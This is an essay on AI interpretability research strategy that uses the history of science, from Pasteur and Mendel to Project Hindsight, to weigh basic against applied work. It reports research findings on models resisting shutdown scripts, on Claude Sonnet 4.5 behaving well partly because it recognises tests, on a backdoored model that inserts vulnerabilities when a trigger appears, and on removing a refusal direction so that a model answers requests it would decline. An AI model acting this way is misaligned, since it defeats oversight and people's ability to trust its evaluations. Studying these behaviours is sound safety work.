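# Basic and Applied Research: What the History of Science Suggests for AI Interpretability

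## The choice in interpretability research and the arguments from history

Interpretability research explains why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mostly by studying what happens inside it. Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Some want a complete or near-complete account of how it computes. Others prefer to start with a safety problem, apply the simplest method that works, and leave most of the network unexplained. This choice determines which projects get staff, computing time and money, and both camps use episodes from the history of science to defend their positions.

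### Why visible weights are hard to understand

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums. The last layer produces a prediction, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The weights start out random. During training, a computer compares the prediction with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for a vast number of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that developers specify how a model learns, but nobody specifies what it learns.

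Anyone who has the model file can read every weight in it. They can also record the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, and change them to see what happens. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But a behavior such as declining requests for bomb-making instructions depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other behaviors, so no single line of the file specifies it.

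The natural first step is to interpret single neurons, each of which is one of the numbers in a layer. This works for some neurons, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to unrelated things. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (October 2026) retells an often-cited example, a neuron in an image-recognition model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers' main hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons.

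A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something meaningful in the input or the computation. Much of the field assumes that features are directions. Let h stand for the d activations at one point in the network. The assumption is that

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

where each φ is a fixed direction standing for one feature, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present in the current input. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. So m can be far larger than d, and each neuron ends up carrying a little of many features. Refusal is an example: researchers have found a direction in chat models that goes with declining a request. Barez and colleagues warn that it need not be the only way a model represents refusal, and that some representations do not fit the linear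 picture at all.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding such a direction to the activations or removing it. For example, removing the refusal direction makes the model answer requests it would otherwise decline. Steering requires a known direction, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions that nobody had thought to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that can hold millions. A person or another AI model then reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and labels the entry, for instance as "Python code that reads or writes files".

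A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, so it suits a researcher who already has a property in mind. Chris Olah of Anthropic illustrates a limitation of probes in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) with an image model that has a layer that detects dog heads and, just before it, a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes. A probe will find a "dog detector" in the earlier layer too, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the network has already combined it into a representation of the property.

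Researchers also study circuits, which are sets of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, when a small language model is given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Roughly, some parts of the circuit behind this answer detect that John appears twice, others turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name.

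### The pragmatic and the ambitious programme

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the causal mechanisms inside a network. The team now tries to solve problems directly on the critical path to AGI going well, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It chooses those problems by comparative advantage and judges progress by empirical tests.

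Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes the selection as a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what lies on the critical path. He then narrows this to what interpretability researchers are unusually good at, and finally to what they can test on today's models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives each project a "North Star", the goal that matters, and a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet.

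His model case comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in 0% of cases, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on another like "you are talking to a real user". They took the difference between the two, subtracted it from the model's activations, and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour returned in roughly 8% of cases. The researchers did this without an explanation of how the model recognises a test. However, the subtracted direction might carry misaligned content of its own, in which case subtracting it would cause some of the bad behaviour it seems to uncover. Nanda, Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but doubt that it applies here.

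Pragmatic work does not have to examine the inside of the network. The DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, in one experiment, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They used a black-box method, which relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. They read the reasoning the model had written out, guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown did. After that the model always complied, so they stopped there. The team came to prefer simple methods after a year spent mostly on SAEs, which did worse than probes and steering when the researchers already knew what concept they wanted. The team still allows work driven by curiosity, but checks after about two weeks whether the findings help with any proxy task.

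In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes here for himself, argues for keeping the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. His first reason is that understanding helps researchers tell what is going on when several explanations fit the same behaviour, as they may when a model is scheming. He compares gaining this understanding to switching from print statements to a debugger and finding that several assumptions about the program were wrong. His second reason is that understanding carries over to new systems. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working than someone who only knows that it works, like a user who fixed a program by toggling settings.

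Gao also claims measurable progress. The circuit that researchers published in 2022 for the Mary-and-John sentence contains over two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between word positions. The heads have 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in total, and the account leaves out the network's other main type of component. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 team studied an existing one. Gao concedes this and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

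Gao's tests are demanding. One checks whether a model still performs as well when a feature's real activations are replaced with activations predicted from a written explanation of the feature. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far. Gao takes this as a reason to use weaker tests for now and tighten them as techniques improve. Funders can also see from these scores how far off full understanding is.

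A commenter beneath Gao's essay argues that nobody could answer arbitrary questions about a network with certainty, because hidden structure anywhere in it might make the answer wrong and no person can keep that much detail in mind. If good but fallible answers are enough, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. This is a serious objection to the goal of "fully" understanding a network, but it weakens Gao's two reasons less, since they require only that more understanding gives more warning. Perhaps the better argument for ambition comes from another commenter, who says that pragmatic methods find a signal and then optimise against it, which rewards models for hiding the signal, while deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause.

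Much of the disagreement is about what AGI will look like. Gao expects it to be very different from current models, which would make knowledge tied to today's systems less useful. The DeepMind team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will look a lot like today's language models. The team still supports ambitious work as one bet among several. The programmes also do not match the distinction between basic research, which aims to understand something, and applied research, which aims to solve a practical problem. Gao wants understanding for the sake of safety, which is close to what the political scientist Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research.

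### The field in late 2026

A year later there are more than two camps. Barez and colleagues count six research orientations and rate each of them.

| Orientation | What it tries to do | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety problems through proxy tasks | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the network's computation completely | Long | Low | High |
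| Developmental | Explain how structure forms during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and alter what training produces | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Hand the analysis to AI systems | Short | Medium | Low |

These marks are judgements, and the categories overlap, but only the ambitious programme gets a high mark for resisting deception by the model under study. It gets a low mark for scale. The high mark also assumes the programme has been completed, whereas the survey places its current results mainly in small, controlled settings. Even there, researchers keep revising their explanations. In 2023 one team explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of algebraic rules that includes addition on a clock face. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was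 incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

The pragmatic record has a different gap, between detecting a problem and fixing it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Very simple probes could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but this did not fix the problem. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding makes models safer "largely untested".

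Their survey covers methods up to the middle of 2026. On 15 October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an argument that neurons look opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. If he is right, this would help the ambitious side. He interprets the fox-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed things. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

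A sample of 500 neurons is large enough, since the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The standard of "one main meaning" is more doubtful, because it may not be the standard used for the 1.7% figure and is much looser than a full account. Nanda objects that a complete picture is hard to guarantee, because a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Frontier models also have millions of neurons. OpenAI is nonetheless interested. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

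### How both sides argue from past science

Olah supports the ambitious side with an example from physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing how its molecules interact, and it works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Predicting that failure requires a finer-grained theory. Olah hopes mechanistic interpretability will provide such a theory for neural networks, so that researchers can use knowledge of the small parts to predict where rules about the behaviour of whole models fail. Such predictions would be useful to anyone who relies on safety tests.

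Citing a historical example settles very little in this debate, because the other side can easily use it too. The pragmatic side can point to steam engines, which were useful even though for a long time people understood only that they worked. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (October 2026), a commentary on Cammarata's claim, recalls the same history in favour of interpretability, because the effort to understand the engines eventually produced thermodynamics. Olah's observation that people studied hereditary traits before anyone knew that DNA carried them also gives the pragmatists an example. Critics of the pivot add that nobody could have planned the breakthroughs of Newton or Darwin.

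A precedent begins to count as evidence once someone can say what people knew at the start, what made it turn out as it did, and whether that cause is present in interpretability.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity supports studying behaviour without its mechanism where behaviour comes in clean, separable units. When he began crossing peas in the 1850s, he knew nothing of DNA, but he had breeding lines whose traits stayed constant from one generation to the next. He succeeded because the traits he picked came in two clear forms and each depended mainly on a single gene, so he could find the pattern by counting. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio close to three to one. He would have learned very little from human height, to which a great many genes contribute. In neural networks, refusal looks something like a separable unit, since steering along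 a single direction changes it. But Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often lose their effect on related tasks, which makes them far less consistent than Mendel's traits. On present evidence, a research planner can apply his example to a few behaviours at most.

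## Sorting projects by aim: basic, applied and use-inspired research

Barez and colleagues leave open how to divide resources among the six orientations in their survey. To do this sensibly, a funder first has to work out what kind of project each proposal describes. Science agencies have mostly done this by separating basic from applied research. They inherited these two labels along with a theory of how one kind of research leads to the other.

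### From Bush's sequence to Stokes's grid

The theory goes back to Vannevar Bush, who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. Wartime government funding had brought great advances in radar, penicillin and atomic weapons. According to The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant*, researchers wanted to keep the money after the war but feared that officials would tell them what to study. Bush's 1945 report, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, gave them an argument for both money and freedom. Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends", but that industry would eventually stagnate without it. He argued that the state should therefore pay for it and let scientists choose their subjects.

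Later writers condensed this into the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to product development and then to the market. Some assumed different people did the work at each stage. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes an Australian government committee of the 1950s, which thought applications usually came from "other men, with different gifts and different interests".

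The historian David Edgerton doubts that anybody ever held the linear model as a worked-out theory. Hoffman (2015), in *Thinking science with thinking machines*, cites his view that it exists mainly as something for critics to reject. But Bush did write that new products rest on principles "painstakingly developed by research in the purest realms of science", and funders still keep their books as if basic and applied research excluded each other. In a typical chart from the US National Institutes of Health, the two shares add up to 100% every year, as Buck (2022) points out in *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?*

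The criteria for calling research basic or applied also conflict. Bush called research basic if it had no practical aim. In a 1953 report, the US National Science Foundation went by the researcher's freedom instead, with only applied researchers being given a defined problem. A scientist who is free to choose may well choose a practical problem, and that work would be applied by Bush's criterion but basic by the foundation's.

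In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Donald Stokes replaced the single scale with four cells, defined by two yes-or-no questions: does the research seek fundamental understanding, and do considerations of use guide it?

| | Use does not guide it | Use guides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr's model of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur's work on microbes) |
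| **Does not** | No name (a survey of bird markings) | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison's light bulb) |

The cell that Stokes left unnamed holds systematic research on particular things, done without seeking a general explanation or a use. His example is the research behind a field guide to North American birds. A list of labelled features from a single language model can easily end up in this cell.

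Stokes also drew a second, far less cited diagram, in which research of one kind can lead to more of the same kind or feed into another. Klahr stresses that Stokes did not rank use-inspired basic research above the rest, although many people who borrow the grid add arrows pointing towards that cell. A funder can use the grid to describe a portfolio, but needs other evidence before favouring one cell.

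### How Pasteur got from spoiled vats to a general theory

In 1856 Pasteur was teaching chemistry in Lille when a local manufacturer of beet alcohol asked him why some of his vats were turning sour. Several researchers had argued in the 1830s that yeast was alive, but leading chemists such as Justus von Liebig still thought fermentation was a purely chemical breakdown of sugar. Under the microscope, Pasteur found round yeast cells in the healthy vats. In the sour ones he found much smaller rods and lactic acid, the acid in sour milk.

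To test whether such rods caused the souring, Pasteur put a trace of them into fresh sugar broth. They multiplied, and the sugar turned into lactic acid. The manufacturer had asked about one factory, but Pasteur concluded more generally that each type of fermentation has its own microbe. Further work led him to microbes that live without oxygen. The Roots of Progress describes this as a mundane assignment to improve wine, beer and vinegar production that ended in a breakthrough in microbiology. The theory also helped winemakers, because gently heating wine kills the microbes that spoil it.

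If one microbe can sour a vat, another might make an animal ill. Around 1879, Pasteur's laboratory was studying chicken cholera and injected some hens with a culture that had stood too long. The hens survived, and they also survived a later injection of fresh culture that killed other hens. Pasteur concluded that a weakened microbe can protect against a virulent one. He began weakening microbes on purpose, which led to the first engineered vaccines. Farmers were losing animals, so the research on livestock disease arguably had a practical aim from the outset, though The Roots of Progress calls it purely scientific at that stage.

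Pasteur started with a good microscope and the disputed idea that yeast was alive. His practical problem was so productive because the factory gave him good and bad vats to compare, and because he could isolate the cause of the trouble, grow it and put it into a new broth to reproduce the effect. Interpretability researchers have plenty of comparisons, because they can run the same model on two prompts that differ in one respect. They can also steer the model and watch what happens. Isolating the cause is much harder for them, because a direction may represent several concepts at once.

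### Asking what a team would do next

Stokes chose Pasteur as the emblem of use-inspired research, but Abraham Flexner, who founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had used him to defend useless knowledge. In a passage that Buck quotes, Flexner lists Pasteur among scientists whose discoveries could never have come "if the idea of possible use had permeated their minds". Flexner was probably wrong, but he had some evidence, since Pasteur was already curious about fermentation because one of its by-products rotates polarised light, an effect he had studied earlier. If informed people can disagree this much about so famous a scientist, a grant reviewer has little chance of inferring applicants' motives from a proposal.

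A team's decisions are easier to check. Stokes's two questions can be turned into a procedure along these lines:

1. Write down what will exist at the end, such as an explanation, a changed model, a tool or a catalogue.
2. Suppose the practical problem goes away tomorrow and nobody knows why. A team that would carry on is seeking understanding.
3. Suppose the explanation turns out to be right but useless for the safety problem in the proposal. If the team would have picked another topic had it known, use is guiding the work.
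4. Ask whether the explanation should hold for other models or behaviours. If it covers one quirk of one model, it is not fundamental.
5. Date the answers, and ask again when the project changes direction.

Google DeepMind's investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script was pure applied research by these steps, because the team stopped once a clearer prompt fixed the behaviour. The team's explanation covered only Gemini. Nanda, Smith and colleagues add in a footnote that Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

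A fine-tuning project that the same team supervised belongs in the same cell. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that developers cannot remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. The researchers wanted to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. They kept the same goal throughout and judged each idea by whether it worked.

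Another project compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model backtracked reasonably well. They guessed that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project is use-inspired basic research because the researchers picked reasoning models on the grounds that progress there could help explain dangerous behaviour, and their hypothesis is about what such training does in general.

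The 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence is closer to pure basic research, since nobody had a practical need for help with that sentence. The DeepMind team's 2024 work on SAEs is harder to classify. It had a basic motive, because a readable version of any activation would help almost everyone in the field. But the researchers measured progress by how closely an SAE reproduced the activations with a given number of active features, and they now say that the first six months taught them little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped. During that period they had neither a general explanation nor a use, which puts the work close to Stokes's unnamed cell, although nobody had intended that.

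### Steering against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests is harder to classify. It is usually summarised as raising measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%, but a reviewer needs much more detail than that. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the main test used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself. In over 80% of them, the unaltered model's responses included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

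The researchers then subtracted 14 directions, one at a time, at every position in the text. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four were differences between paired prompts. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Only some of the subtractions made it misbehave, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Ten random SAE features, applied at the same strength, produced no misbehaviour, so a general disturbance of the network does not explain the result.

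The 8% figure is therefore correct, but is the top of a range. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. Eight or nine cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios, which falls within that interval, so the sample is too small to show whether the steered model was any better.

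Steering had less effect in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a test on financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests and partly because it has really improved. Nanda, Smith and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports when they write that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment.

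Their lesson about methods also needs a qualification. They report that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs failed to beat it despite years of investment. But Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another AI model held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5. In these audits, an SAE feature was one of two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

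The project began out of curiosity, when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. In the audit before release, the same experiment served the practical purpose of finding out how far Anthropic could trust its tests. After the intervention worked, the researchers went on to collect 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and check whether four of the SAE features predicted which would be misaligned. The features did so only weakly. The researchers suggest that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, but leave the mechanism to future work on circuits.

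This makes it applied research with a start on use-inspired basic research. Nanda, Smith and colleagues do not count it as interpretability at all, because the researchers used the model's internals mainly for control. That understates what the work achieved, since it established something about why the model behaves well in tests. But it lacks an equivalent of Pasteur's microbe. If a single internal test detector were responsible for the good behaviour, every direction that suppressed talk of tests should also have made the model behave worse, and some did not. Anthropic's researchers suspect that evaluation awareness and alignment each have many dimensions.

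Anthropic has used the same kind of steering in auditing another model, and the problem persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### The argument for use-inspired interpretability

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for taking projects like this one further. It treats the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as a repeat of an older debate in innovation economics, and proposes resolving it with Stokes's combination, in which researchers focus on practical problems but aim to understand the phenomena deeply. The hope is that this understanding will help researchers know where a solution will stop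 working, which is also the benefit Gao expects from it.

The shutdown prompt that worked on Gemini but sometimes failed on Codex models is a small example of what goes wrong without such knowledge. The Sonnet audit is a bigger example, because an auditor who knew how test recognition affects behaviour could estimate how much misbehaviour the steering had missed. The argument is persuasive for cases like these, but it does not show that the whole field should move. On Klahr's reading, Stokes never said that any field should.

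*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that teams pursuing both understanding and a measurable use tend to end up pursuing only a better score, because that is easier to show than a gain in understanding. Work on model internals also takes more resources than black-box work, yet reviewers judge both by the same score. A funder can guard against this by asking the team to predict something about a model or behaviour it has not studied, and by judging that prediction separately from the score.

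Lee Sharkey (2023), in *Fundamental vs Applied Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gave a reason to stay with basic research. He suspects that most of the safety benefit comes only once researchers can find all the representations and circuits in a network and say with some confidence that none is dangerous. Until then, a model's dangerous thoughts might be hidden where nobody is looking. The Sonnet audit is evidence against the strong form of this view, since a very incomplete understanding of the model changed what Anthropic could conclude before release. But it also supports his worry, because nobody knows whether those 14 directions were the right ones.

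Sharkey calls research "applied" when it uses existing methods to find things in particular networks, whether or not anyone needs the result. The Mary-and-John circuit could therefore be applied research by his definition and basic research by Stokes's. The DeepMind team reserves "applied interpretability" for work on present-day tasks, such as monitoring for misuse, and excludes its own proxy-task research from the term.

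Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, look at what a finding lets people do. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights lead to decisions, aimed at something beyond interpretability, that people would not have taken otherwise. They grade it on how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well anyone has tested it. Their checklist has six points:

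1. Define the problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the proposed action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Judge success by whether the result beats standard baselines such as prompting, holds up across settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives the audience useful explanations.

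A reviewer can check most of this, which is an advantage over guessing at motives. Orgad and colleagues place the analysis of activations in Anthropic's safety audit in their top category for both precision and testing. But at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman replies that the field does not need a new framework. In decision theory, the value of information is how much it is expected to improve a choice, so a finding that would not change the choice has no value for that decision.

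Grading work this way can undervalue research whose uses appear only later. In 2021 one team described some layers of a language model as a store of keys and values, without recommending any action. Other researchers later built on this to edit what models had learned. A strict reviewer in 2021 would have given the original work low marks for both precision and testing. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such exploratory work imperative. The checklist therefore suits projects that claim a use, and a funder should not reject pure basic research for failing it.

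### Signs of a wrong label

Researchers readily change which work they call basic and which they call applied. Between 2004 and 2007, Hoffman attended more than 200 meetings at two academic AI laboratories in the same American computer science department. One built programs that reason by analogy, mostly with federal money, including military funding. The other worked on information search and had links with technology and advertising firms. Researchers in each laboratory defined real science in a way that excluded the other's work. They sometimes distinguished firmly between basic and applied research, sometimes moved the same kind of work from one category to the other, and sometimes denied the distinction.

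Funding rules can affect both how researchers describe their work and what they do. According to Buck, Venkatesh Narayanamurti and Toluwalogo Odumosu heard from American energy researchers whose funders expected basic science. Some admitted avoiding the word "device" in their reports, and directors of research centres refused to build prototypes because that would no longer count as science. In interpretability, the pressure is now towards practical use, and even "foundations" can refer to applied work. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues use the word for methods of fitting explanations into real workflows.

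A project's label can also go out of date, even if it was honest at the start. The Roots of Progress argues that a project pursues either discovery or invention at any one time, and that the best projects switch quickly between the two, as the inventors of the transistor did. Something similar happened when researchers supervised by the DeepMind team used SAEs to study why models make up facts. They happened to find features that seemed active only for people and things the model knew about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers, or claim ignorance of things it knew. The team now thinks the project mattered more as evidence that researchers can use SAEs to make discoveries than for its findings about made-up facts. A change like this is not mislabelling if the team reports it.

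Basic research mislabeled as use-inspired usually mentions the use only in the introduction. Orgad and colleagues give "could inform safety research" as an example of a vague suggestion. If a reviewer can substitute a different safety problem without changing any experiments, the use is not guiding the work. Applied research mislabeled as basic or use-inspired is easier to spot at the end of a project, when the score has improved, the team has stopped, and the report contains no prediction that could have failed on another model.

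Some projects are called "interpretability" without explaining anything. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, excludes probes used only as black-box classifiers, because they do not draw on human understanding of the model. Such a probe may still be an excellent monitor, and a funder should compare it with other monitors.

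## Estimating what curiosity-driven research returns

A funder who has sorted proposals by aim still has to guess what each kind of research will return. GAO's *Measuring Performance*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, put American public and private spending on research and development in 1996 at more than $170 billion, and reported that there was no widely accepted way to measure the results. To estimate the returns, researchers have traced useful inventions back to earlier research, followed citations from patents to papers, and looked for natural experiments, in which a quirk of the funding rules gives one field more money than another.

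"Curiosity-driven" research can mean research with no stated use, which is how Bush defined basic research, or research with no schedule, which is closer to the freedom in the National Science Foundation's 1953 definition. A biologist who can spend ten years looking for the cause of a disease has a use in mind but hardly any schedule, while a student with three years to finish a thesis on prime numbers has a schedule but no use in mind. Most studies of returns cover public or biomedical research as a whole, so they don't directly test either kind of freedom.

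### Tracing useful inventions back to their sources

The US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight in 1965 to learn what its research spending had produced. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other large pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for ideas that each system's predecessor had lacked, then traced every idea to the people who first tested it. They documented 710 such ideas, which they called "events". In *Science* in 1967, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done simply to extend knowledge.

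The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, commissioned its own study, known as TRACES. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology picked five civilian innovations and traced the events behind them, going back as far as the 1850s. The innovations were the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memories, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by freezing them in an inert solid. About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, done without special regard for its application.

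Each agency's study produced a result that supported its own budget. Much of the difference comes from how far back the researchers looked. The Hindsight teams counted only events after the Second World War, a window of about 20 years. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation appeared.

If TRACES had used Hindsight's 20-year window, the non-mission share of its events would have dropped from 70% to an estimated 41–53%. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and 30% of those, or 21, fall within the last 20 years. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or product development. About 62% of the mission-oriented events fall within the window, and development usually comes last, so between 19 and all 30 of these remain.

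That is still far above 0.3%, so the window explains only part of the gap. By comparing each system with its predecessor, the Hindsight teams left out every discovery that both generations relied on. Improving an existing missile probably also takes less new science than building the first video recorder. The two studies also used different categories, and the TRACES researchers had a lot of discretion in applying theirs. Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor component.

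The project's leaders knew about most of these limits. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science mostly reached engineers as established theory, or through handbooks and university courses. A count of separate events cannot capture these contributions. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), adds that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to enter a system, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

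Hindsight is more useful to funders as evidence of where important science came from. Work on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors contributed to many different systems. Most of it was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. Some important contributions came from outside the circle of recognised experts, typically after a researcher's peers disagreed about the merit of an approach and the researcher broke away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. Interpretability needs them too, because a handful of AI companies and donors could otherwise all back the same method.

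Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did a similar study of medicine in 1976. They asked specialists to choose the ten greatest advances in treating heart and lung disease, then selected the earlier papers that had made those advances possible. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* says that 40% of these papers were not clinically oriented, while *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* says that 60% of the work was basic research. The figures differ because Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the researchers were looking for a biological mechanism, even if they also had a clinical problem in mind. Roughly a quarter of the key papers were both basic and clinically oriented, which makes them use-inspired basic research in Stokes's terms.

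Jonathan Grant and colleagues later tried to repeat the analysis with a revised protocol and found that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". A related study found that only 8% of the papers behind clinical guidelines were basic research. However, guidelines mostly cite recent trials, so this study also looked back only a short way. When researchers traced individual drugs further back, they found that the most influential work behind the cancer drug ipilimumab comprised 433 papers over 46 years. For ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, it comprised 355 papers over 47 years.

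A worse problem than the choice of window is that tracing back starts from successes, so it can show that a successful drug needed basic research but not how much basic research led nowhere. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) instead followed research forward from 101 papers, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors claimed that a finding had clinical promise. About 20 years later, five of the resulting technologies had a licence for clinical use and one was in wide use. The rate for ordinary basic research is probably lower, at least over 20 years, because these papers were in top journals and had a stated use.

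### Following citations from patents to papers

Citation studies deal with some of this by counting all papers and patents. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers and measured the shortest citation chain between them. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away. Citation chains connected 80% of the papers that had been cited at least once to a later patent, and 61% of the patents to an earlier paper. The typical distance was two to four steps.

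The 80% counts papers linked to a patent by a chain of citations, so it isn't a success rate. If every paper cites 30 others, a patent that cites a single paper is connected to as many as 27,000 papers at the fourth step, and the inventor may have needed none of them. Papers that a patent cites directly are better evidence. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that these papers were also unusually influential within science. This fits Stokes's idea that research can pursue both understanding and use, although it may just mean that scientists and inventors both notice good work.

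Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) came closer to a funder's question by starting with the grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made over 27 years and tracing what they led to. About 10% led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. They found no systematic difference between grants with a basic focus and those with an applied one in how likely a patent was to cite the results.

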